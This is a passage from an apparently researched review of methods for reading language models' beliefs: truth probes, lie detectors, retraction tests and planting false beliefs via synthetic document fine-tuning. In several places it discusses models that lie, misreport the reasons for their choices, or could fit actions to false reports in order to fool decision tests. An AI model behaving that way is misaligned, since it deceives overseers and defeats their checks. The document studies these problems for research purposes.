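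Results from other layers support this reading. On the training questions, the probabilities recovered from layer 10 were the most coherent of any layer tested, with an average distance of 0.014. But their correlation with the truth was −0.47, so events with a high recovered "probability" tended to be unlikely. The method cannot rule this out, because reversing the sign of z₁ throughout the autoencoder would give an equally good solution. Researchers have to use the true or stated probabilities to decide which end of the scale means "likely".

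### Testing whether the model holds the recovered number

A variable that tracked only a question's wording could also look like a probability. On a six-sided die, the probability of rolling any given face is 1/6, and the probability of rolling a face other than that one is 5/6. A variable that detected the words "other than" would have opposite values for the two questions and correlate perfectly with the correct answers, without encoding anything about dice. To rule this out, researchers could check whether the recovered probability still follows the truth among questions with the same wording.

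Researchers could also run the method where it should not find a probability, for example by pairing questions about a red die with the same questions about a blue one. The sign reversal would then push z₁ to represent colour, and the formula would turn it into two numbers that add up to about one. If these sums were as close to one as those from the original method, the closeness of the original sums would not be evidence of a belief.

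Coherence would be better evidence if the training had not imposed it. Researchers could train the autoencoder on opposite questions and then test other rules, such as whether the probabilities of the six faces of a die add up to one. A method that gave 0.25 to each face coming up and 0.75 to that face not coming up would satisfy its training constraint, but the probabilities of the six faces would add up to 1.5. Another test is whether the method ever gives "the total is more than 16" a higher probability than "the total is more than 15", which it never should. Success on these tests would suggest that the activations themselves have the structure of probabilities.

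Even then, the model might not use the recovered number. Zhu and colleagues leave it to future work to change z₁, put the resulting activations back into the network and see how its answers change. Researchers would first need to put back an unedited reconstruction, since compressing the activations into ten numbers might itself disrupt the network. They would also need to compare the effect of changing z₁ with the effects of equally large changes to the other nine numbers.

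Editing the last layer's activations would show little, because the network computes its next token directly from them. The edit could change the number Gemma is about to write without affecting anything else it does. A better test would be to edit an earlier layer while the model reads a description of a die, and then ask about several events in separate continuations, so that it couldn't copy one answer from another. If a single edit raised the probability of rolling a 5, lowered the probability of not rolling a 5 by the same amount, and changed which bets the model accepted, this would be good evidence that the model uses a shared probability.

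## Probes trained on true labels and the model's own errors

Zhu and colleagues trained their autoencoder without the correct answers. Most researchers who look for a language model's beliefs instead train a probe on statements they have labelled true or false. When the model believes something false, this training penalizes the probe for reporting that belief, so it isn't obvious that such a probe could ever detect the model's false beliefs.

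Suppose a model has beliefs about 1,000 statements and is right about 900. A probe that read those beliefs perfectly would score 90% against the truth. A probe that scored 95% would make only 50 mistakes, so it must be right about at least 50 of the 100 statements the model gets wrong, and on those it differs from the model's belief. If all 50 of its mistakes were on statements the model gets right, it would differ from the model on 150.

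A probe might gain the extra points by learning to reject every popular saying. Suppose 70 of the model's 100 errors are popular misconceptions that it accepts, and its activations also indicate whether a statement is a popular saying. If the model also correctly accepts 20 true sayings, rejecting them all corrects 70 errors and introduces 20 new ones, raising the number of right answers from 900 to 950. The probe then disagrees with the model on 90 statements, and anyone who used it to predict what the model would tell the public would miss all 70 misconceptions.

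If the model's errors had nothing in common, a simple probe would have no such rule to learn. The true labels would then match the model's beliefs nine times in ten, and training on them might well recover the beliefs, including the false ones. So a probe trained on true labels can read a false belief, but its overall accuracy doesn't show whether it does. Even a probe that scores exactly 90% could disagree with the model on up to 200 statements. The probe's score on the model's 100 errors is more informative, because a probe that read beliefs perfectly would score zero on them.

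Researchers often train probes on statements so easy that the model almost certainly has them right. The labels for belief and truth are then identical, so the data can't distinguish the two, as in the wet-street model's first town. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates a similar ambiguity with a game in which a model should tell an ally a secret bit and tell a rival the opposite. With allies, the true bit is also the answer the game requires. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B until it answered every rival falsely. A probe trained on conversations with allies then ranked the true bit almost exactly backwards in conversations with rivals, with an AUC of 0.006. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the first probe's failure doesn't show that the model had stopped representing the truth. The prompt states the bit, so the second probe may only have read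 a copy of it, but the labels in the ally conversations coincide either way.

### Early truth probes

In 2022, Burns and colleagues tried to train probes without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair of texts, one answering "yes" and the other "no". It trains a probe to give the two texts probabilities that add up to one, and penalises it for giving both a probability of one half. They hoped that only something like truth would satisfy both conditions.

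But a probe can meet these conditions without tracking truth. For example, it could favour "yes" for every question about Europe and "no" for every other question. Its probabilities for the two answers would add up to one, and it would never be unsure. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) describes a later theoretical result along these lines, that for any probe the method finds, an arbitrary one has the same training loss. Levinstein and Herrmann showed in 2023 that these probes, like Azaria and Mitchell's, failed on negated sentences.

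*Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) confirmed earlier findings that probes trained on correct answers were more accurate than the models' own answers. The models may encode correct answers that they don't output, or the probes may have done better because they learned from many labelled examples, while the models had to answer without any. After fine-tuning on correct answers, one model, GPT2-XL, did better overall than a probe on the original model, although the probe was still 1.7% ahead on one dataset. So at least some of the probes' advantage could have come from the labels.

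### Statements the model neither accepts nor rejects

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object to using true labels as a proxy for what a model knows. We can check on a map that Bissau isn't in Congo, but the model may have learned otherwise, or may never have come across Bissau. They argue that a probe trained on labels taken from the map reflects the labeller's choices. Its scores are also hard to interpret, since a score of 0.5 could mean that the model is unsure or that the probe can't separate statements of that kind.

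They also object to sorting every statement into "true" or "false", and add a third category, "neither". A statement is true for the model if what it has learned gives the statement a probability above some threshold, say 0.8. It is false if its negation passes its own threshold, and "neither" if both fall short. In the example, if 40 of the 100 statements the model seems to get wrong are "neither", it has only 60 false beliefs.

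To get examples of the third category, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They then tested 16 open models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. Probes with two categories often confidently called the invented statements true or false, even after the researchers gave them a way to abstain. These probes also did worse on subjects that were not in their training data. A new method with three categories, which examines every token in a sentence instead of just the last, did better on both counts. Its directions for "true" and "false" were far from exact opposites, so a statement could fail to look true without looking false.

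The invented names are a weak substitute for real uncertainty, because a probe could succeed by detecting unfamiliar words. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say the examples need further validation.

A bigger difficulty is that their method is open to their own objection. Its "true" and "false" labels come from a geographical database, a drug database and a dictionary. The method has a statistical guarantee that the set of labels it returns will include the correct one with a chosen probability, but "correct" means correct according to these sources. Their test of whether the model uses the direction also relies on the factually correct answer. Given a sentence such as "The city of Riga is in", they shifted the activations along the "true" direction and measured how much more this affected the probability of "Latvia" than that of a random word. The standardised effect was 0.439 for the new method,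 0.411 for one earlier probe and 0.155 for the simplest. If a model believed that Riga was in Estonia, a direction that carried its belief should favour "Estonia", but this test would not count that as a success.

### How far a truth direction reaches

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a truth direction if true and false statements lie towards opposite ends. If a model used one such direction for every subject, researchers could find it on subjects the model gets right and then use it to read the model's beliefs on subjects it gets wrong. Reading false beliefs this way therefore depends on how well a direction carries over from one subject to another.

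In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions of those statements. They used four Llama base models and their assistant versions.

| Model | Layer (base, assistant) | Topics that carried over (base, assistant) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12, 13 | 0, 0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 13, 13 | 4, 4 |
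| Llama 3.1 8B | 12, 13 | 4, 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33, 33 | 5, 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that Levinstein and Herrmann had found a limitation of weaker models, not of probes. The trend supports this conclusion, but they counted any AUC above 0.5, meaning anything better than chance, as a success.

They also used a probe to filter answers to trivia questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered each question 20 times, and 55.29% of its answers were right. A probe trained only on simple statements accepted 80.26% of the answers, of which 64.06% were right. It therefore accepted 93% of the right answers and about 65% of the wrong ones. This makes it a poor filter for errors, but it might be a better measure of the model's beliefs than these figures suggest, because the model may have believed some of its wrong answers. It can't have believed all of them, since its answers to a single question could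 contradict each other. To test whether the probe tracked belief, researchers could check whether the wrong answers it accepted were the ones the model gave most often.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) examined every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect from layer 4. But between layers 4 and 10, it almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. The early direction evidently depended on whether the sentence contained "not", and it didn't start to work for both kinds of statement until the middle layers. An experimenter who tested only plain statements would have had no reason to prefer the later layers.

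Asking the model "Is the following correct?" before each statement also changed the direction. For simple facts, the new direction was almost at right angles to the original. Directions also carried over badly to harder tasks. At layer 25, a probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUC of only 0.57 on statements about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82, so the activations did contain usable information.

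For sums with three operations, such as (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13, even a probe trained on such sums scored only 0.59 with the added question. The probe may have failed. But if the model can't do the sum without writing out its steps, it may have no belief about the answer, and then even a probe that read the model's beliefs accurately would score poorly against the truth. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the models' own answers, so their results don't distinguish between these two explanations.

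### False beliefs from another era

A model playing a role can fluently state falsehoods that it may or may not believe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* compares falsehoods that a historical person would have accepted with ones the same person would have rejected. For Darwin, the first kind includes the claim that an invisible "aether" transmits light. Both kinds are false, so a probe that tracked only factual truth would score them alike.

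The researchers used 15 personas with 120 statements of each kind. They probed Llama 3.3 70B at layers 30 and 56, and Qwen 3 8B at layer 24. They rescaled the probes' scores so that ordinary falsehoods average 0 and ordinary truths average 1. The table shows how much three kinds of training raised the scores of false statements.

| Training | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sample answers in character | +0.05 | +0.04 |
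| Open Character Training | +0.12 | +0.09 |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | +0.15 |

Open Character Training starts from a written account of the character's worldview and also trains the model on descriptions of itself as that character. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, here mostly harmful medical advice, has the side effect of making it behave badly in general. The emergent misalignment row covers different falsehoods, which deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible.

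The statements were just as false after training as before, so the higher scores must come from changes in the models. This is the best evidence here that the scores of a probe trained on facts can depart from those facts when the model does. It is less clear that the probe tracks belief. Llama's score for the era's falsehoods was 0.43 after training on sample answers, which implies that it was about 0.38 before. It seems unlikely that an ordinary assistant is more than a third of the way to believing in the aether, so the probe probably responds in part to how plausible a statement sounds.

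The small rise for role-play might then mean that the model doesn't believe its lines, or that role-play doesn't change whatever the probe measures. The original probe ranked chat-formatted statements no better than chance at layer 30, although it ranked them well at layer 56, with an AUC of 0.92. This makes the 0.12 for Open Character Training weaker evidence, because the paper also reports that result for layer 30.

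The researchers also trained a new probe for each retrained model, again using today's facts as labels. If the retrained model had come to believe some of the false training statements, these labels would push the new probe back towards the truth and hide part of the change. But with emergent misalignment, the old probe showed rises at least as large as the new one did. Jayabahu found that refitting can greatly change a probe's scores. For one prompt, a refitted probe and an unchanged one were both perfect on conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one scored 0.986.

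### Lie detectors and personas

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answer questions as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's "default belief", meaning what it consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. A good detector should therefore flag the flat-earther's answers, even though they suit the character.

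In the first test, every false answer followed a persona's prompt and every true answer followed an ordinary one, so a probe could succeed by detecting the persona. In the second, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the persona's prompt. In another test, the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false one obeyed it. If the model was asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, for example, the true answer might be "(13)" and the false one "[11]". The table gives AUCs for Llama. For most probes, the researchers chose the earliest layer that did best on held-out training data, usually a middle layer.

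| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The new probe's mixture | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

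All but one of the earlier probes ranked answers mostly backwards in the last test, so what they learned evidently mixed obedience with truth. The exception failed completely on a different test. The new probe's training data included prompts that told the model to give wrong answers, which separated truth from obedience. That makes its perfect score in the last column unsurprising, but its 0.976 on personas is good evidence that the change helped. Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests for specific confusions, yet it scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona's prompt.

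However, these scores can't show whether the new probe detects the model's beliefs or the facts. Before testing, von Klinski and colleagues asked each question five times under the ordinary prompt and discarded it if the assistant's answer was factually wrong. This filter suits their aim of testing whether probes could recover knowledge that a model demonstrably has, but it leaves only questions on which the default belief is true. In the example of 1,000 statements, it would keep the 900 and drop the 100. On those 900, a probe that perfectly detected beliefs would give the same answers as one that perfectly detected truth.

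### Labels for beliefs

Researchers could instead take the labels from the model's own answers. A false belief then no longer lowers the probe's score, and if the model's answers match its beliefs on all 1,000 statements, a probe that reads those beliefs perfectly scores 100%. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions from its activations while it was still reasoning. A probe that combined information from many tokens was right 88% of the time, compared with 32% for a linear probe and 28% for the same many-token design trained on random labels.

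This approach assumes that the model's answers express its beliefs. If the model says something it doesn't believe about 30 of the statements, a probe that reads its beliefs perfectly will match 97% of its answers, and a probe that matches more is predicting what the model will say. As Tran notes, earlier work found that a model may encode the right answer while giving a wrong one. The assumption is most doubtful when a model lies, which is when researchers most want a probe to work.

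Unsupervised methods such as contrast-consistent search use constraints instead of either kind of label. They assume that the model's beliefs satisfy these constraints and that nothing else in its activations does. The first assumption is doubtful because some models assign a statement and its negation probabilities whose sum is far from one. The second is false because the probe that answers "yes" about Europe also satisfies the constraints. Penalising uncertain outputs also rules out the third category, because it pushes the probe to label a statement true or false even when the model represents it as neither.

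A third option is to train a probe in any of these ways but test it only where the model is known to be wrong. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used a related design to test whether a model's own activations predict the correctness of its answers better than another model's activations do. The three models, compared in pairs, were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage. On questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, they gave an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. The study predicted whether answers would be correct and did not read beliefs about statements, but a similar problem could arise there. The many cases in which a model's beliefs match the truth can hide a difference between belief and truth that shows up in the rest.

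They trained on all the questions and applied the restriction only in testing. That precaution matters here too, because when the model is wrong about a statement, its belief is always the opposite of the truth. A probe trained only on such statements could learn either one and reverse it if necessary to match the labels. The test must also include both falsehoods that the model accepts and truths that it rejects. If 80 of 100 errors were accepted falsehoods, a probe that called everything true would match the model's beliefs on those 80.

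Such a test assumes that researchers know what the model believes in the test cases. A wrong answer isn't enough to establish that, because it might be a guess or part of a role. Researchers could keep only questions that the model gets wrong in the same way across many wordings, when it has no reason to mislead, but they would still be relying on its answers. They could also plant false beliefs, as in *Believe It or Not*, but would then have to check that the model had really adopted them.

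The questions that von Klinski and colleagues discarded would be a good place to start. If the assistant gives the same wrong answer every time, a probe that tracks the assistant's default belief should classify that answer as honest, while a probe that tracks the facts should classify it as a lie.

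## Checking a reading of beliefs against what the model does

To test a probe on questions the model gets wrong, researchers need independent evidence of what the model believes. The model's behaviour can provide it, because a belief should affect what the model does next, whether or not the belief is true. In the sprinkler town, for example, the wet-street model's 0.96 was a good guide to the watering even though it was a poor guide to the weather.

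### Taking back a wrong answer

In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) studied whether a model takes back a wrong answer it has just given. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 2 7B to name, for example, a politician born in New York City. If a model answered "Hillary Clinton", they asked it separately where she was born. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies to such questions contradicted it, so that the model had the knowledge to notice its mistake. Then they placed the answer after the original question and let the model continue writing.

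The models rarely took these answers back. Llama retracted 26% of them, OLMo 13% and Qwen 11%. On questions asking for the child of a little-known parent, Llama retracted 15%, OLMo 1.5% and Qwen 3%.

Yang and Jia trained linear probes on 2,400 right and wrong answers to general-knowledge questions, none of which involved retraction. When they applied the probes to the models' own answers, the scores predicted which answers the model would retract much better than which were right. Where the facts and the model's behaviour differed, the scores followed the behaviour, which is good evidence that a probe trained on true labels can detect a false belief. The simpler explanation that the probes detected uncertainty fits less well, because uncertainty predicted retraction much less accurately.

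Yang and Jia also steered the models by shifting the activations at the last token of the answer. Shifting the activations towards "wrong" made all three models retract over 70% of their answers, including correct ones, while shifting them towards "right" nearly eliminated retractions.

The shift might only have controlled whether the model kept writing. Without steering, Llama stopped immediately after 74% of its answers to the first set of questions, so it couldn't retract them. Yang and Jia therefore added "is" after each answer to make Llama continue. The table gives the results. Its last column is calculated from the published figures, assuming that right and wrong answers were equally common.

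| Llama 3.1 8B, with "is" added | Wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 57% | 12% |
| Steered towards "wrong" | 97% | 96% |
| Steered towards "right" | 32% | 0.5% |

Adding "is" more than doubled retractions of wrong answers, so stopping early explains part of the effect, but steering still made a large difference. The direction could mean "take this back" rather than "this is wrong". Researchers could test this by checking what the steered model writes about a politician who was born in New York. If it invents another birthplace, steering has probably changed a belief about the answer. If it retracts the name and then gives New York as the birthplace, steering has probably only triggered a retraction.

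Even on the more favourable interpretation, the probe reads what Yang and Jia call a momentary belief. Llama treats Clinton as a New Yorker in one chat but says in another that she was born elsewhere. Like the witness in Elga and Rayo's example, Llama has a belief for each task, and the probe's reading predicts only what Llama will do in the current task.

### Decisions and stated probabilities

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the probabilities a model states can account for its decisions. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. In a separate chat, it diagnoses the disease in 40 of the 100. If 24 of those 40 are ill, compared with 6 of the other 60, the model has distinguished between patients using information missing from the probabilities it stated.

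The formal condition is that once we know the stated probability p, the model's action A gives no further information about the true state θ:

Pr(θ | p, A) = Pr(θ | p).

An agent that acted on p would treat all patients with the same p alike, apart from random variation unrelated to their health. This holds whatever the agent wants, as long as how much it values an action depends only on the action and whether the patient is ill.

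A model that chose at random and stated random probabilities would also meet this condition. Yamin and colleagues therefore also require that, as p rises, the model's choices shift towards actions worth relatively more if the patient is ill. They prove that if both conditions hold, an approximately rational agent that held the stated beliefs could have produced the same data.

Yamin and colleagues tested models on four medical tasks, with 200 cases per task and five runs per case. Two tasks used real records of heart disease and diabetes, and two used probability models that an expert had built for children with a fever and for crying babies. The tested models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The table shows how much the error in predicting the true state fell when the researchers used the model's action as well as its stated probability.

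| Task | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.4% | 9.9% | 22.4% | 14.6% |
| Crying | 6.3% | 6.9% | −3.5% | 11.1% |
| Fever | −0.1% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| Diabetes | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | about 30% |

A more sensitive statistical test found leftover information in all 16 combinations, though the table shows there was often little of it. Some could come from imprecise reporting rather than concealment. If a model rounds both 27% and 33% to 30%, its actions may still reveal the original figure. Different goals for different patients could also produce leftover information. A model that gave more weight to avoiding missed heart disease in older people would diagnose them more readily, and since older people are more often ill, its actions would predict illness better than its stated probabilities alone. Yamin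 and colleagues accept that no observer could tell this apart from a difference in belief.

The second condition clearly held in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly failed in one, Llama 4 Scout on fever. The other six were borderline.

They also tested coherence using the law of iterated expectation, which says that a probability must equal the average of the probabilities one would hold after learning some further fact. Suppose a model gives a patient a 40% chance of being over 60, and would put the chance of heart disease at 35% if so and 10% if not. Before learning the patient's age, it should say

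0.4 × 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.20.

The models usually violated this rule by much more than a simple statistical predictor trained on the true probabilities did. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily follow the rule well, so checking coherence is a poor substitute for checking what a model acts on.

Passing the decision tests would not prove that a model holds its stated beliefs. A deceptive model could pass by choosing its actions to fit its false reports.

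### The reasons a model gives

A model can also misreport why it made a choice. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked models to choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes (for drugs, efficacy, adherence, safety and durability), and neither was better on all four. The models also had to name the attribute that mattered most.

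For each of eight model settings, Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression to the choices on 400 problems and used it to predict the choices on 100 new ones. The regression gives each attribute a weight, and the attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice is the inferred driver. The predictions matched 80.4% of the models' choices, but the attribute a model named matched the inferred driver only 61.0% of the time.

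That 61% needs some adjustment because when the regression predicts the wrong choice, its driver favours the option the model rejected, so a model that names an advantage of its chosen option can't match. If models always named such an advantage, they would match on about 76% of the correctly predicted choices. But naming an advantage at random would also often match, because many options have only one or two. With random ratings and a model that picks the option with more advantages, random naming would match about 59% of the time. The models' explanations therefore contain some information about their choices, but less than a 61% match with four attributes to choose from might suggest.

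The weights also reflect both the model's beliefs and its goals. A large weight on safety could mean that the model expects safety to have a large effect on patients' health, or that it gives avoiding harm priority over curing disease.

### Planting a false belief

Researchers can be more confident about what a model believes if they give it a false belief themselves. In April 2025, Rowan Wang and colleagues published a procedure for this called synthetic document fine-tuning. One language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents in which a falsehood is treated as true, and another model trains on them as if they were ordinary text. For example, the documents might give 450°F as the normal temperature for baking a cake. The usual temperature is still 350°F, so a probe's reading should change after the training if it tracks the model's belief, but not if it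 tracks only the facts.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether the model adopted the belief requires much the same methods as checking any other belief.

*Believe It or Not* tried several of these methods on 24 falsehoods of varying plausibility, mostly using Llama 3.3 70B. Some tests required the model to use the falsehood in a task that didn't mention it, such as writing software for an oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. Models given the falsehood in a prompt and models fine-tuned on it both did well on these tasks and passed standard truth probes. But when another model argued against the falsehood, the prompted models often gave it up, while the fine-tuned models usually defended it unless it contradicted basic knowledge.

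A truth probe can classify a falsehood as true even if the model would drop it after a few objections. The probe may have been right about what the model believed before the objections, but it didn't measure whether the belief would last. Fine-tuned beliefs could also depend on the task. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find mistakes in a text.

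A stricter test looked for any direction in the activations that separated planted falsehoods from truths, including truths planted in the same way. It detected most of the falsehoods, but none of those about events after the model's training data ended, and only two of the five about earlier events. The model may still believe a falsehood that the test detects. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text did, and the test may have picked up traces of this.

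Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to adopt any claim placed in a special tag. They counted a response as showing belief if it acted on the claim without citing the tag as its source. For claims not used in training, the share of responses to simple questions that showed belief rose from 9% to 86% after training on 10,000 other facts. These beliefs were weaker under repeated objections than those from fine-tuning on a single claim.

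Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on claims without mentioning the tag. This raised the measured belief rate in several tests, but the model might only have learned to stop mentioning the tag, so they also measured how strongly its internal activations pointed towards words such as "false" and "wrong". When given a false claim, the original model showed a strong signal and the trained models showed almost none. This is evidence that the trained models had stopped treating the claims as false, although training might instead have changed how the network represents disbelief.

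### Belief or performance?

*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current measures can't distinguish a model that believes something from one that is acting as a character who believes it. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* gives an example. After training on documents saying that a certain claim is false but that Qwen3 believes it, the model acted as though it believed the claim only when the prompt identified it as Qwen3. It had learned how Qwen3 behaves. Someone who tested it only under that name would have concluded that the training had instilled a belief in the claim itself.

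Planting a belief can also change a model's other beliefs. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, training changed a 3-billion-parameter model's related beliefs as expected, but also changed some unrelated ones. An 8-billion-parameter model's unrelated beliefs were steadier, but its related beliefs didn't always change to match the planted one. Sutradhar and Roger found that fine-tuning on a single claim made models worse at telling real things from invented ones. A probe might then rate the planted claim as true because the model had become more credulous in general, so researchers should also test falsehoods they didn't plant. Sutradhar and Roger did this with their measure of internal disbelief and found that the fine-tuned models still disbelieved other false claims.

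Ordinary errors may be quite different from planted ones. A planted falsehood usually has to displace something the model had already learned, and thousands of documents repeat it within a short period of training. Llama's mistake about Clinton came from failing to use what it had learned, and the wet-street model's 0.96 came from accurate records of the wrong town. A probe that detects planted claims might miss both kinds of error. Researchers could plant a more natural error by training a model on unrepresentative records from which it infers something false.

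### What each check would miss

A model that doesn't retract a wrong answer may believe it, or may have information that the answer is wrong and not report it. Steering helps tell these cases apart only if the direction represents the belief rather than the decision to admit an error. Researchers can also plant a belief, which lets them choose what to look for without relying on the model to report its beliefs honestly. But the model may only act as if it holds the planted belief, or the planted error may be unlike the ones they want to detect.

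Researchers can use a model's choices to infer the beliefs it acts on, but only if they know its goals. Suppose they vary the loss L from dead plants in the garden example and keep the loss from wasted water at one unit. The model should switch from skipping to watering when L equals its odds of rain, p/(1 − p). For the wet-street model, those odds are 0.3/0.014, or about 21. If the model actually treated dead plants as twice the stated loss, it would switch at about 10.7, and researchers who relied on the stated losses would infer a probability of 0.91 instead of 0.96. More choices of this kind would not expose the mistake, because all of them would fit a belief of 0.91.

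Researchers could correct for this by adding a decision in which a fair coin determines whether the garden has already had enough water. A model that accepted the stated losses would switch at L = 1, while one that counted the loss from dead plants twice would switch at L = 0.5. If the model switched at 0.5, they could double the 10.7 and recover the 0.96. The correction works only if the model believes what they say about the coin and has the same goals in both decisions.
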